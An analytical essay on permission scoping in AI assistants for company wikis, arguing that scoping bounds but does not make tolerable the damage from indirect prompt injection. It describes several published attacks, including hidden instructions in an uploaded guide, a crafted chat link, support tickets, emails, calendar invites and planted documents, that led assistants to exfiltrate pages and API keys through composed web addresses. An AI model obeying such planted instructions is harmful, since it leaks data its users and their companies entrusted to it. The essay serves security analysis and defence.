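# Permission scoping for AI assistants in company wikis, and its limits where most pages are open to all staff

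## How a wiki assistant reads company pages, and what permission scoping promises

A company wiki is a website where employees write instructions, plans, meeting notes and reference pages for one another. Notion and Atlassian's Confluence are two common products. Many companies also run a ticket system. In Jira, Atlassian's ticket system, each ticket records one piece of work, such as a bug to fix or a customer's complaint, with a description, comments and a status.

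The makers of these products now offer AI assistants with them. Atlassian has Rovo, Notion has Notion AI, and Microsoft has Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with documents in SharePoint, its system of internal sites and shared files. An employee types a question, and the assistant finds relevant pages and writes an answer from them. Because a wiki usually holds some pages that not all staff should see, the makers use permission scoping, which restricts the assistant to the pages, tickets and files that the person asking may open. Scoping is meant to stop the assistant from revealing confidential information to colleagues who shouldn't see it. People also rely on it to limit the damage when an attacker plants instructions in a page and the assistant follows them, but that use needs a separate justification.

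### Who decides what an employee can read

Confluence groups pages into spaces, often one per team or subject. Atlassian's *Confluence permissions structure* describes three levels of access. Confluence administrators assign global permissions for the whole installation, each space's own administrators manage its space permissions, and content restrictions narrow access to particular pages. The employee who creates a space automatically becomes its administrator and can open it to named people, groups or anonymous visitors, according to Atlassian's help pages. Jira keeps tickets in projects, which can also be private to a team or open more widely.

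A group is a list of accounts that receive permissions together, so changing access for ten people takes one edit instead of ten. Groups also divide control over access among administrators. Atlassian notes that a space administrator with no wider administrative role has to rely on other administrators to change who belongs to a group.

An employee's access is the sum of many grants made by different people at different times, so it may well be that nobody ever decided what she can read overall. Some of what she can read will be open pages, meaning pages or tickets that every employee with an account can read, whether or not anyone intended it. Pages can be open without anyone having been careless, since Atlassian itself describes Confluence as "open by default".

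### One question, from sign-in to answer

Suppose an engineer asks Rovo how the company handles refunds. She is the asking user, the signed-in person whose request the assistant is answering, and every later check depends on the identity she signed in with. These assistants use the company's ordinary sign-in. Microsoft, for instance, applies a customer's existing multifactor authentication to Copilot.

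Atlassian describes the next stages in an engineering article on Rovo's search, which Rovo Chat also uses. First, a language model rewrites the question. It corrects spelling, handles acronyms and may add information about the user, so that "when is the next holiday" becomes a question about holidays in the US.

The rewritten query then goes to an index, a copy of the company's content that Atlassian has prepared for searching. Links called connectors also let the assistant read over 50 applications outside the wiki. Rovo copies most or all of the content of some, such as Google Drive and Slack, into the index, and for a few, such as Gmail, it uses the application's own search instead. Rovo finds candidate pages in two ways. One method, BM25, scores pages by the words they share with the query. The other compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text,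 and picks the pages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The query also includes a permission clause that excludes pages the engineer isn't allowed to open.

The index holds far more than she can see. Atlassian's *Rovo data, privacy, and usage guidelines* describes storing the content of each file from a connected application together with its permission settings. Microsoft likewise builds one organisation-wide index from a customer's SharePoint files and returns a result only to users who already have access to the underlying content. Restricted material is therefore stored in the same index as everything else, and filtering each query keeps it confidential.

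Further models rank the remaining pages by relevance and by signals such as popularity. Rovo then checks permissions again, this time with the product each page came from. The second check helps because an index can lag behind its sources. Microsoft, for example, warns that permission changes can take up to 24 hours to appear for content from Copilot's connectors.

When Rovo writes an answer, it splits the pages into short passages, ranks those again and gives the best ones to a large language model along with the question. Each passage includes its page's title and address, so the answer can cite the page. In Notion, the model receives the request before any search, determines whether to search and writes the query itself.

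A wiki assistant can do more than answer questions. Rovo Chat can also create wiki pages and tickets and search the web. Its Deep Research mode breaks a request into steps, searches, and refines its results based on what it finds. Each of these actions is a tool call, a request from the model that other software carries out. What the model has just read can therefore influence what it searches for or does next.

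Rovo checks twice whether the engineer may open the page before the answering model reads it. These checks don't cover who wrote the page or where the model's output will go.

### How a page can give orders

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) explains why language models are vulnerable to instructions hidden in documents. Developers train modern models to follow instructions in ordinary language. When a user asks for a summary of a document, the application combines the document and the request into one text and passes it to the model. If an attacker controls the document, it can contain sentences that the model mistakes for the user's instructions. Developers can mark where the document begins and ends and tell the model to obey nothing between the marks, but Microsoft classes this defence as probabilistic, meaning that it makes the attack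 less likely to work but does not rule it out. Microsoft also describes reliable detection of these attacks as an open research problem.

An injected instruction is text that an attacker places in something the assistant reads and that the assistant follows as a command. Security researchers call the technique indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker is not the person using the assistant. The technique works even in a plain text file, and an attacker can hide the words from human readers by, for example, setting them in white on a white background.

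A user's reach is everything that user can read, and so everything a scoped assistant can read when acting for them. Blast radius is the data and systems that one successful attack can affect.

In a hypothetical company with 1,000 wiki pages, 800 are open to all staff, 150 are restricted to the engineering team and 50 to human resources. An engineer can reach 950 pages through the wiki assistant. This follows the rule in Atlassian's *How Teamwork Graph connector permissions are kept in sync*, under which anyone on the site can access an unrestricted document through Rovo Chat, but only the owner can access a private one. Suppose a customer files a complaint that ends with an instruction to look up passwords in the wiki and add them to the reply. If the engineer asks the assistant to handle the ticket and it follows the customer's instruction, it can search the engineer's 950 pages but not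 the 50 restricted to human resources.

How much the customer gets depends on who can see what the assistant writes. If only the engineer sees the answer, the passwords aren't exposed to anyone new. If the assistant can post a comment that the customer sees, it has an exit route, a way for text it has read to get to someone not entitled to it, and text from any of the 950 pages may leak. If the assistant can also edit pages or send messages, those actions add to its blast radius but not to its reach, which covers only what it can read. The planted text also stays in the ticket. If a human resources manager asks about the same complaint next week, the assistant follows the planted instruction again with her reach, which exposes the 50 pages too.

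### What the makers promise

In Atlassian's *Rovo is designed for transparency*, the entries for Chat, Search and Agents each state that the feature follows existing permissions, so a user without access to a Confluence page will get no content from it. The entry for Skills, which are packaged tasks such as creating tickets, states that a Skill can neither show nor act on content that the user cannot otherwise access. Atlassian's *Power teamwork with AI built responsibly* adds that two people may get different results because their access differs. It also explains that a user's permissions apply across products, so someone asking in Confluence can get an answer that draws on Jira, or on a connected outside application, if her permissions there allow it.

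Microsoft says Copilot's access is "always scoped to the signed-in user's permissions". Its privacy guidance has long included a promise to show users only organisational data for which they have at least view permission. Microsoft revised that guidance on 18 August 2026, and according to Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*, the promise remains. Notion similarly says, "Notion AI never widens your access."

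These are the makers' descriptions of their own software, and a bug could make any of them untrue. The makers also promise fairly little, only that the assistant will not exceed the permissions the customer has already set. Atlassian tells customers who do not want their content to appear in colleagues' answers to have an administrator set the permissions appropriately, and Microsoft also leaves it to the customer to give the right people the right access.

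### From "nothing new" to "little harm"

The makers promise that the assistant shows users nothing they could not have found by opening pages themselves. That does not mean an attack through the assistant would do little harm. The engineer is allowed to read the company's passwords page and the complaining customer is not, but the passwords can still reach the customer even when every permission check gives the correct result. The Hacker News (2026) reported demonstrations against Rovo in which data a user was permitted to read was sent out without that user choosing to send it.

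People do infer the second claim from the first. Microsoft's security page for Copilot states that an attacker who succeeds with an injection gets only the data that the user can access, and that this "helps to contain the potential damage". It does help, since some limit is better than none, and the same passage lists further defences, including classifiers that look for injections, human approval for actions such as sending email, and the removal of unnecessary ways for data to leave. But the passage doesn't indicate how much data that limit leaves exposed. Microsoft's 2025 article says that indirect injection attacks rely on the application having the user's level of access, so the attacker uses the same permissions that limit the attack.

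Valeri Colon, a Community Champion on Atlassian's user forum and not an Atlassian employee, makes a much stronger claim in *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?* (2026). A user had asked whether hidden instructions in a file could get Rovo to ignore its safety rules. Her short answer is no, and she gives permission checks as one reason. But permission checks only determine which text the model can read, so they don't stop it from following instructions in that text. Her other reason is that Rovo treats file content as data and not as commands. That would be enough if it were always true, but Microsoft's account of how models process text gives little reason to expect that.

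Sentra, a data-security vendor, makes a more careful claim. It calls limiting what Copilot can access the most effective structural defence against indirect injection, and it expects a dramatic reduction in what an attacker can retrieve where sensitive data is open only to people who need it. The benefit depends on that condition, and guidance from Microsoft suggests that its customers often fail to meet it. *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* ranks oversharing, which is giving access to more people than the content's owner intends or the work requires, as the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot. Its example is a SharePoint site with sensitive personnel documents that somebody had shared with nearly the whole company. Nobody noticed while people had to navigate to the site by hand, but Copilot brings the documents up when a question matches them.

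That example also weakens the reassurance that an assistant exposes "nothing new". Permissions may be unchanged, but some overshared pages were safe in practice because nobody knew where to look, and an assistant that searches by meaning removes that protection. An attacker who injects an instruction can make the assistant do the searching.

Set out in full, the argument that permission scoping limits the damage from injection has two premises:

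1. An injected instruction can reach no more than the asking user can.
2. That reach is small enough for its loss to be tolerable.

The conclusion that the loss from an injected instruction is tolerable depends on both premises. In the invented company, premise 1 holds perfectly, yet an attack through the engineer's assistant can still reach 95% of the wiki. Premise 2 is not enough on its own either, because an intern who can open ten harmless pages is a poor target only if his assistant cannot open anything else.

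Different parties have to ensure that each premise holds. Premise 1 depends on how the maker built the product, and the maker can test it once for all its customers. Premise 2 depends on what each company has put in its wiki and whom it has given access. Even within one company, it can be true for an intern and false for the finance director. Atlassian, Microsoft and Notion cannot promise premise 2, and their guarantees quoted above do not cover it.

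Even premise 1 has exceptions, because some assistants do not use the asking user's permissions. Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions* describes agents that answer using their own access and can reveal pages that the person asking cannot open. When an automation rule calls an Atlassian Rovo agent, the agent can retrieve whatever the "connecting" user named in the rule may read, regardless of who triggered the rule.

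## Whose permissions the assistant uses

Whether premise 1 holds depends on which account the assistant reads with. A permission check takes an account, an action and a page, and returns yes or no. If the assistant uses the asking user's account, an injected instruction can make it access only what she can access. If it uses somebody else's account or its own, her permissions don't limit the attack. The standard example of this problem comes from a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s.

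### The compiler and the billing file

In his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, whose customers shared its machines. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on which language features its customers used, so its staff had the compiler write them to a file called STAT in the compiler's own directory, SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.

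A customer learned the name of Tymshare's billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in the SYSX directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler can't refuse to write in other people's directories, because customers have good reasons to ask for that. It can't refuse to write in SYSX, because somebody with legitimate access might want output there. A built-in list of sensitive files would require a new version of the compiler whenever staff added a file. He argues that the compiler failed because it ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer who ran it and its license from Tymshare, and had no way to specify which one a particular write relied on. A program is a confused deputy when it holds authority from one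 party and another party tricks it into misusing that authority.

Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose one of its two authorities for each request. With the customer's authority selected, a request to open BILL fails, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the scheme was hard to extend. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for them to give.

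### When the assistant can read more than the person asking

A wiki assistant has the compiler's problem if its maker gives it a service account (an account that belongs to a program) with access to the whole wiki. In the invented company, that account could read all 1,000 pages, including the 50 restricted to human resources. An engineer could then ask what her colleagues earn and get an answer without tricking the assistant, because the wiki checks the service account's permissions instead of hers. An injected instruction could also make the assistant read any of the 1,000 pages, even if the person asking were an intern.

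Scoping closes this gap with the two checks described earlier. The engineer's identity goes with her request, so the search removes the 50 human resources pages before ranking. Rovo's second check then catches any page restricted since the index last updated. The model can't reveal the salary page because it never receives the page's text. An injected instruction can change what the assistant searches for, but the search software still applies the filter for the engineer's account. This is close to Tymshare's first repair because the assistant uses the invoker's authority for every read, although the wider authority still exists in the shared index.

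Atlassian's *Rovo agent permissions and governance* extends the rule from reading to acting. The agent can't comment or delete a Confluence page if the user can't. An attacker who gets an instruction into an intern's session therefore can't make the agent delete pages that the intern couldn't delete.

### When the assistant has exactly the user's access

Suppose permission scoping works perfectly, and an engineer asks the assistant to deal with a customer's complaint that ends with an instruction to look up passwords and add them to the reply. The customer can see comments on the ticket.

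| Step | Permission check | Result | Who wanted this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the complaint | May the engineer open this ticket? | Yes | The engineer |
| Search the wiki for passwords | Which matching pages may she open? | The passwords page, among others | The customer |
| Read the passwords page | May she open it? | Yes | The customer |
| Post a reply on the ticket | May she comment here? | Yes | The engineer, though the customer chose part of the text |

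Every result is correct, so there is no permission bug to fix. The problem is that the permission system has no access to the last column, which shows whose words led to the request. It can identify only the account that made the tool call, and that is the engineer's either way.

PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated an attack of this kind against Rovo. A user asked for help organising Jira tickets and uploaded a document containing hidden instructions. PromptArmor says such instructions could also come from support tickets, web pages and connectors.

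Hardy briefly mentions a closer parallel than the compiler. When a customer runs a program, the program gets the customer's authority, and he notes that Trojan horses depend on this. A Trojan horse is a program that appears to do what its user wants while using that person's access for its author's purposes. In the ticket attack, the software isn't malicious and the attacker contributes only a few sentences, but a stranger still gets the use of the engineer's access. Tymshare's repair would make no difference, because the assistant already uses only the engineer's authority. Capabilities would help if the engineer gave the assistant access to only the ticket and the refund policy, but she would have to know in advance which pages the answer needs, and she asked the assistant in order to find them.

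The records may not separate the user's actions from the attacker's either. According to a feature request in Atlassian's issue tracker, when Rovo changes a field in a ticket, the ticket's history attributes the change to the user, as if she had edited it by hand. An investigator with only that history could not tell that an assistant was involved, let alone that it was following someone else's instruction.

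Scoping therefore prevents an injected instruction from making the assistant read pages that the asking user cannot read. It does not protect the pages that the user can read, though other factors may limit the loss, such as the model receiving only a few passages at a time.

### What the upper bound is worth

Defenders of scoping can accept all of this and still reply that it usefully limits what an attack can reach. Without scoping, an injected instruction could reach all 1,000 pages in the index through any employee. With it, an attack through the engineer reaches 950 pages, and an attack through a salesperson reaches only the 800 open ones. The 50 pages protected in the engineer's case are the human resources pages, which are probably among those the company would least want exposed. Even when there is no attacker, scoping stops employees who lack access to those pages from getting at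 them by simply asking the assistant.

Unlike most defences against injection, this limit doesn't depend on how the model behaves. A well-written instruction may get past the markers around untrusted text, but as long as the software enforces the filter, a scoped search can't return a page that the user can't open, however the instruction is worded. An attacker who has completely fooled the model can still access only what that user can.

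I think the defenders win this part of the argument, in the sense that an unscoped assistant would be clearly worse.

Their reply doesn't settle whether losing the other 950 pages would be tolerable, which is the subject of premise 2. They also assume the assistant uses the permissions of the person who asked, but some assistants don't.

### Rules that read with their builder's access

A Jira automation rule performs actions, such as assigning new complaints to the support team, when something triggers it. A rule can also call a Rovo agent, a version of the assistant that somebody has set up with its own instructions and sources. Atlassian's *Automate Rovo agents* explains that the person building the rule connects Rovo to it so that agents can act on that person's behalf. The agent then reads with the builder's permissions, whoever triggers the rule.

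Atlassian's *Rovo agent invoked by manual trigger/playbook*, an undated ticket in the company's issue tracker, describes a test of this arrangement. The reporter restricted a Confluence page to certain people and set up an agent that searched the space containing it. A rule ran the agent and posted its output as a comment on a ticket. When a user without access to the page triggered the rule, the comment included a link to it, but Confluence refused to open the page when the user clicked the link. When the same user used the agent in Rovo Chat, the agent left the page out.

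A link to a page that won't open is a small leak. The comparison with chat is more informative, because only the route changed while the agent, user and page stayed the same. It is a single report, but it supports the defenders' claim that scoping works in chat and shows that the same protection doesn't apply to rules.

The reporter suspected the search ran under a broad service account. Atlassian replied that agents in automations instead always use the permissions of the connection user, the person whose account connects Rovo to the rule, because automations have to run when no user is present. It called the behaviour intended and turned the bug report into a feature request.

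The reporter had set the rule's "actor" to the user who triggered it, but that setting seems to have controlled only what the rule did in Jira, such as posting the comment. The connection determined what the agent could read. So the rule, like the compiler, had two sources of authority, and an administrator could easily believe that the actor setting also controlled what the agent read.

Zimmerman (2026), in *Discussing governance for Rovo agents within Automation flows*, gives the example of a rule that asks an agent to find tickets similar to a new one, then posts the findings as a comment. If the rule's builder can see most of the company's projects, people who read the comment may learn about tickets they can't open. Wallace Chen, an Atlassian employee, replied with a diagram that labels this default arrangement "Escalation risk".

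Another participant in the thread suggested showing each reader only the parts of a comment that their own permissions allow. Chen objected that Jira stores a comment as fixed text and checks only whether a reader may see it. To filter it per reader, Jira would have to track the source of every sentence. People would also lose their shared record, since a manager might approve a request "based on the data above" while the requester saw different data. As he pointed out, employees could paste a summary of a restricted page into a comment long before Rovo. But those employees had read the summary and chosen to post it, whereas a rule can post an agent's output without anyone reading it first.

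Injection makes this arrangement much worse. Suppose an administrator in the invented company, who can open all 1,000 pages, builds a rule that runs an agent on every new complaint and posts its answer where the customer can read it. A customer then files a complaint containing an instruction to look up salaries. The complaint triggers the rule without any employee asking the assistant anything, and the agent runs with the administrator's access. If the agent follows the instruction, the rule posts the result for the customer to read. The attack can therefore reach all 1,000 pages, even though the customer can't open any of them. This example combines documented features and isn't a reported incident.

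According to Atlassian's *How to configure the Use agent action*, agents in automations can now edit tickets and post comments directly, but only if someone turns on a setting that is off by default. Leaving it off prevents the agent from making these changes itself, but a later step in the rule can still put the agent's text output into a comment or an email, so the setting reduces the risk less than an administrator might expect.

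Atlassian restricts its coding agent, Rovo Dev, more tightly. According to the ticket *Enable Jira MCP tool access for Rovo Dev in Jira Automation*, when an automation rule starts Rovo Dev, the agent can copy a code repository, create a branch and open a draft change, but has no tools for reading or writing in Jira or Confluence. The ticket explains that the session runs as the connection user, which creates a risk of prompt injection and privilege escalation (gaining more access than one is entitled to). The same reasoning applies to an ordinary Rovo agent that searches Confluence from a rule. The ticket also records that a customer wants Rovo Dev to read the description of the work it is supposed to do, which it can't do when a rule starts it.

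Atlassian's pages differ on whose permissions a rule uses. The governance page states, with no exceptions, that an agent acts on behalf of the person interacting with it. *View and manage agents in your Jira space* describes an agent using a user's account as running for "the person who triggers it". The page on the Use agent action defines the option "Requesting user" as the user who is interacting with *or automating* the agent. That definition fits the behaviour in the bug report, but the label suggests the opposite on a quick read.

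### Agents with permissions of their own

The other option on that page is "Agent account", which gives the agent its own identity. Administrators then choose its apps and groups as they would for an employee, according to Atlassian's *Manage agents in your organization*. This can help because an agent with a narrow account no longer inherits an administrator's access. But an attack is now limited by what the agent can access, regardless of what the asking user can access. The agent may also have baseline read access in open spaces, according to Atlassian, even if administrators didn't explicitly grant it.

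Notion's Custom Agents work this way by design. In Notion's example, a finance team gives an agent called BudgetBot access to its private budget pages, then shares the agent with department heads. The heads can't open those pages, but they can get anything from a short summary to the full text by asking BudgetBot. The finance team wants this, much as Tymshare wanted its compiler to write statistics where customers couldn't. However, access through the agent doesn't change when a page's permissions do. If the finance team removes someone from a private page, that person may still get its contents from BudgetBot until the team also removes the page from the agent or the person from the agent's users.

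In Notion, a new agent doesn't have workspace-wide access unless its creator turns it on and accepts a warning, and creators can't give an agent access to a page that they can't view themselves. These rules limit how much an agent can read, but they don't restrict it to text by particular people.

Notion doesn't let guests, who are people invited to particular pages, put questions to a Custom Agent. But guests can edit pages shared with them, and those edits can trigger an agent that somebody has already configured. They can also see what agents write on shared pages. A guest could therefore, in effect, question an agent by adding an instruction to a shared page and reading the output the agent writes there. Whether this works depends on how the team configured the agent and on whether the model follows the instruction, but the guest's own permissions wouldn't prevent it.

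### When the software doesn't apply the rule

The software can also fail to work as intended, as Microsoft 365 Copilot did in early 2026. Companies can attach sensitivity labels, such as "confidential", to emails and files, and set a data loss prevention policy that bars Copilot from processing anything with a given label. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Copilot Chat still used labelled emails in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue". The problem did not appear to affect other folders, which suggests that the software enforced the policy on only some routes to a user's email.

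Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft issued its advisory on 3 February. The Stack, which saw a log of Microsoft's alerts, reported that on 3 February the company identified the cause and began deploying a patch within three hours, but that the whole episode lasted 28 days. Microsoft told ITPro that it had deployed a configuration update to customers worldwide.

Microsoft also told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, because the user had written the emails. If it is right, premise 1 held, and the assistant was still limited to the user's own access even though the label failed. The label still matters for injection attacks, because it is one way a company can keep material away from the assistant even when the user may read it. While the fault lasted, an injected instruction could have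 reached confidential drafts that the company had tried to exclude. The Stack asked Microsoft whether Copilot had sent any data out of organisations and got no response.

A single fault is little evidence of how often such checks fail, but it shows that a restriction can go unenforced for weeks even when a company has configured it correctly.

### When premise 1 holds

Premise 1 holds when a signed-in person asks a question, the assistant reads only with that person's permissions, and the software applies those permissions to every way the assistant can reach the content. Rovo Chat, Notion AI and Copilot are all meant to work this way. The premise fails as worded when an automation rule reads with its builder's access or an agent reads with its own, because the assistant may then have far more access than the person asking, or there may be no person asking.

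In these cases, an injected instruction can reach no more than the account the assistant reads with, so that is the account whose access a company has to examine. In the invented company, an attack through the engineer's chat can reach 950 pages. To find the limit on an attack through the complaints rule, someone has to look up who built the rule.

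## What attackers obtained from assistants that respected permissions

Two security firms published attacks on Rovo two days apart in August 2026. Both attacks went through Rovo Chat, where premise 1 should hold, and neither broke a permission check. Rovo read only pages and tickets that the signed-in victim could open, yet text from those pages and tickets reached a server outside the company. The attacks show roughly what a stranger can obtain through instructions to Rovo when scoping works as Atlassian describes.

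### The uploaded guide

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes each step of the demonstration with the uploaded document, a "Backlog Guide" of the kind people often find online. Rovo first searches Jira and Confluence, as the user intended. It then follows the document's hidden instructions to add text from the tickets and pages to the attacker's web address and open that address.

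Opening a web address sends that address to the site's owner, who can log every request. The attacker therefore only had to read the log. In the demonstration, the log contained Jira tickets and Confluence documents. PromptArmor says the attack could take anything else that Rovo can read for the user, including content from connectors, but the published example doesn't show this.

Rovo sent the text out through its tool for opening web pages. PromptArmor blames the lack of any protection against web addresses that Rovo composes itself. Such an address can include text Rovo found in the wiki, unlike one the user pasted in before Rovo searched. Rovo opened the address it had composed without asking the user for approval.

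Administrators can switch off Rovo's web search for a whole organisation, but PromptArmor reported that the attack still worked with it off, because Rovo could still use its tool for opening outside pages. The Hacker News noted that PromptArmor is the only source for this claim. It also found nothing on Atlassian's page about the setting to show whether it covers requests that the assistant composes and sends on its own.

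PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click", meaning that it succeeds without any action by the victim. The Hacker News disputes the label because somebody has to give Rovo the poisoned document and then ask for something. It interprets the claim more narrowly, as meaning that the sending step needs no separate approval. That is more accurate but not very reassuring, because uploading a guide and asking for help with it are normal uses of the product. The user would probably not find out afterwards either, since the reopened chat would show suggested ticket updates and no sign that text had been sent out.

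### One click and an API key

The attack in Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) used a link instead of a document. Atlassian allowed links to Rovo Chat to contain a prompt, which Rovo ran as though the user had typed it. An attacker could send such a link to an employee, and if the employee was signed in, one click ran the attacker's prompt. The attacker didn't need to know where the employee worked, because Atlassian's site chose the employee's default organisation. Rovo gave no warning that the prompt had come from a link.

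The software passed the attacker's words to the model as the user's own request, not as part of a document, so this isn't strictly indirect prompt injection, and markers around untrusted documents would have made no difference. The attacker was still able to use the employee's access.

Bugcrowd, a site through which companies pay outside researchers to report flaws, has a record of the case. In that record, *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, loacker describes a video in which an attacker obtains a private API key from a Confluence page. An API key is a secret, much like a password, that a program presents to use a service. According to the record, the technique also worked on Jira and on content from SharePoint and Outlook connectors. SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian's Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data* lists three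 demonstrations in which Varonis obtained Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content containing personal data.

A key that an employee has pasted into a wiki page is more valuable to an attacker than an ordinary page, because it lets its holder into another system that won't check anyone's wiki permissions. An attack that reads the page can therefore cause damage well beyond the wiki.

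In the Bugcrowd case, the prompt had Rovo find the secret and then look at an image on the attacker's server, with the secret included in the image's address. The prompt presented this as a request for help with a picture, and loacker says the indirect wording got past the model's safeguards. Varonis emphasises a different tool, Rovo's ResearchAgent, which can browse websites over several steps without further user input. Varonis says this agent could collect internal content and send it to an outside site in a single run.

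Varonis also asked Rovo what it could read. Rovo listed Jira, Confluence, Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, along with databases, uploaded files and archives. A model's description of its own access is weak evidence. The published demonstrations cover only a few of these sources, but they show that the attack could take content from outside Atlassian's products.

Atlassian received the report on 4 November 2025, paid a $6,000 reward in January 2026 and deployed a fix on its own servers on 8 July, so customers had nothing to install. loacker confirmed that the crafted links no longer run an attacker's prompt. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* notes that customers couldn't fully remove Rovo. Administrators can deactivate its AI features, but they can't switch off Rovo Search.

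### How much weight the two findings can bear

PromptArmor sells monitoring of the AI tools its customers buy from other companies, and Varonis sells data-security software, so there is reason to look for outside support for their claims. RovoBlast has that support because Atlassian accepted the report, paid for it and changed its software. The uploaded-document attack has much less support. PromptArmor says it reported the attack to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, received thanks and a case number two days later, then followed up on 4 June and 29 July without hearing any more.

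Varonis says one click was usually enough, but neither firm published how often its attack worked or measured how much text an attacker could take. The demonstrations show that an attacker can choose what to look for among the 950 pages that the engineer in the invented company can open. They don't establish that an attack would expose all of those pages, though somebody who wants an API key may need only one.

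Neither firm reports any use of its attack against a real organisation. As of 8 August, The Hacker News found neither issue in the US National Vulnerability Database or the US cybersecurity agency's list of exploited flaws. This is only mildly reassuring, because a victim might never notice an attack. The uploaded document left no visible trace in the chat, and Varonis warns that actions under a legitimate user's identity are hard to tell from routine use.

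Atlassian told SecurityWeek, for its article on RovoBlast, that it was working with customers on protective controls and investing in further solutions. It stressed that a user must first give Rovo untrusted content, compared the attack to phishing, and advised customers to verify that content comes from a trusted source. That advice might help with a guide somebody found online, but a support team can't follow it because its job is to read text from strangers.

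The 8 July fix doesn't seem to have closed the document route, since PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks later. The Hacker News could not confirm the route's status after that, and no fix appears to have been publicly confirmed since.

On 24 September 2026, a Reddit user made the more serious claim that poor isolation had let somebody find other people's Rovo sessions, including those of people at other companies, and run code in them. If that is true, premise 1 failed outright. But the evidence is thin. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) repeats the claim with a machine-generated analysis and no independent test, and Atlassian has not publicly confirmed it.

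### Who can put text in front of the assistant

To use an employee's access through the assistant, an attacker first has to get text to it. How hard this is depends on who can write in the places the assistant reads.

A support desk is an easy target because outsiders can submit tickets. In 2025 Cato Networks, a security company, demonstrated an attack through Atlassian's MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for AI applications to use tools in other systems, and Atlassian's server lets them work with tickets and pages. As summarised by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, an outsider files a support ticket containing instructions, and an employee later uses an AI action that reads it. The assistant follows the instructions with the employee's access and can put internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. Willison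 could not tell whether Atlassian had released a fix.

In the EchoLeak attack, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, an outsider emailed hidden instructions to an employee. If Microsoft 365 Copilot later retrieved the email while answering the employee's question, it could follow the instructions using the employee's access. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it had affected no customers.

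Some attacks work even when the employee doesn't ask the assistant anything. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) describes an attack that Orca Security discovered on GitHub, a site where developers share code and file issues (similar to tickets). When a developer opened an online workspace from an issue, GitHub Copilot automatically received the issue's description as a prompt. Hidden text in the description could make Copilot leak a privileged access token, which an attacker could use to take over the project's code. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

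An attacker who uses an uploaded file has to get it to an employee who will use it. That is harder than filing a ticket, but the file can look like something people want, such as PromptArmor's guide to organising a backlog. CodeIntegrity, another security company, used a PDF against Notion's agents in September 2025. When a user asked the agent to work with the PDF, the agent followed instructions hidden in it to read client data from the user's workspace and send it out through the web search tool.

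Inside a company, the attacker may be an employee or someone who has taken over an employee's account. In August 2024, security researchers described such an attack on Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack. The attacker used an ordinary account to post an instruction in a public channel. A colleague had stored an API key in a private channel, which the attacker couldn't read. When the colleague asked Slack AI about the key, it retrieved both messages and followed the attacker's instruction. The answer contained a link with the key hidden in its address, and clicking the link sent the key to the attacker. Slack deployed a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

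The Slack case is important for a wiki with many open pages. Suppose a salesperson in the invented company can read only the 800 open pages but can edit some of them. She adds an instruction to a page about holiday rules. When a human resources manager asks about holidays, the assistant retrieves the page and follows the instruction with the manager's permissions, which cover the 50 restricted pages. Scoping limits the attack to what the manager can read, not what the salesperson can read, so a company can't judge the risk from a junior employee's account by looking only at what that account can open.

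The salesperson's text has to rank among the best matches for something the manager is likely to ask. A complaining customer may not face this obstacle, because an employee who asks the assistant to handle a particular ticket brings the attacker's text to the model directly.

Connectors give an assistant more content and also let more people write what it reads. A company may carefully control who edits its wiki, but once the assistant can also read employees' mailboxes, anyone who knows an employee's email address can write something it may read. Varonis's rule of thumb for all these routes is that anything the model can read "can potentially become an instruction." Calendars have the same problem. The Hacker News reported in January 2026 that Miggo Security had hidden instructions in the description of a calendar invitation, and that Google's Gemini assistant followed them when the recipient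 asked an innocent question about their schedule.

Planted text can also do harm without anything leaving the company, for example by causing a manager to see the wrong sales figures. In *ConfusedPilot* (2024), researchers at the University of Texas at Austin added documents containing false information to a store that Microsoft 365 Copilot searched. Some of the documents contained instructions for the model to prefer them over others, and Copilot repeated the false information to users. Scoping doesn't prevent this when the person asking has permission to open the planted document. The researchers also found that a document could still influence answers for a time after it was deleted.

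### Where the text can go

In the attacks that took data, the assistant used the victim's access. These attacks differ mainly in who could plant the text and how the data got out.

| Attack | Who could plant the text | Whose access the assistant used | How the data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | Anyone with an account in the workspace | The colleague who asked about the key | A link that the colleague clicked |
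| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Anyone who could email an employee | The employee who asked a question | An image that loaded automatically |
| Atlassian's MCP server, 2025 | Anyone who could file a support ticket | The employee who used the AI action | Text posted on the ticket |
| Notion's agents, 2025 | The author of a PDF | The user who gave the agent the PDF | A web request |
| Gemini and Google Calendar, 2026 | Anyone who could send an invitation | The person who asked about their schedule | A new calendar event |
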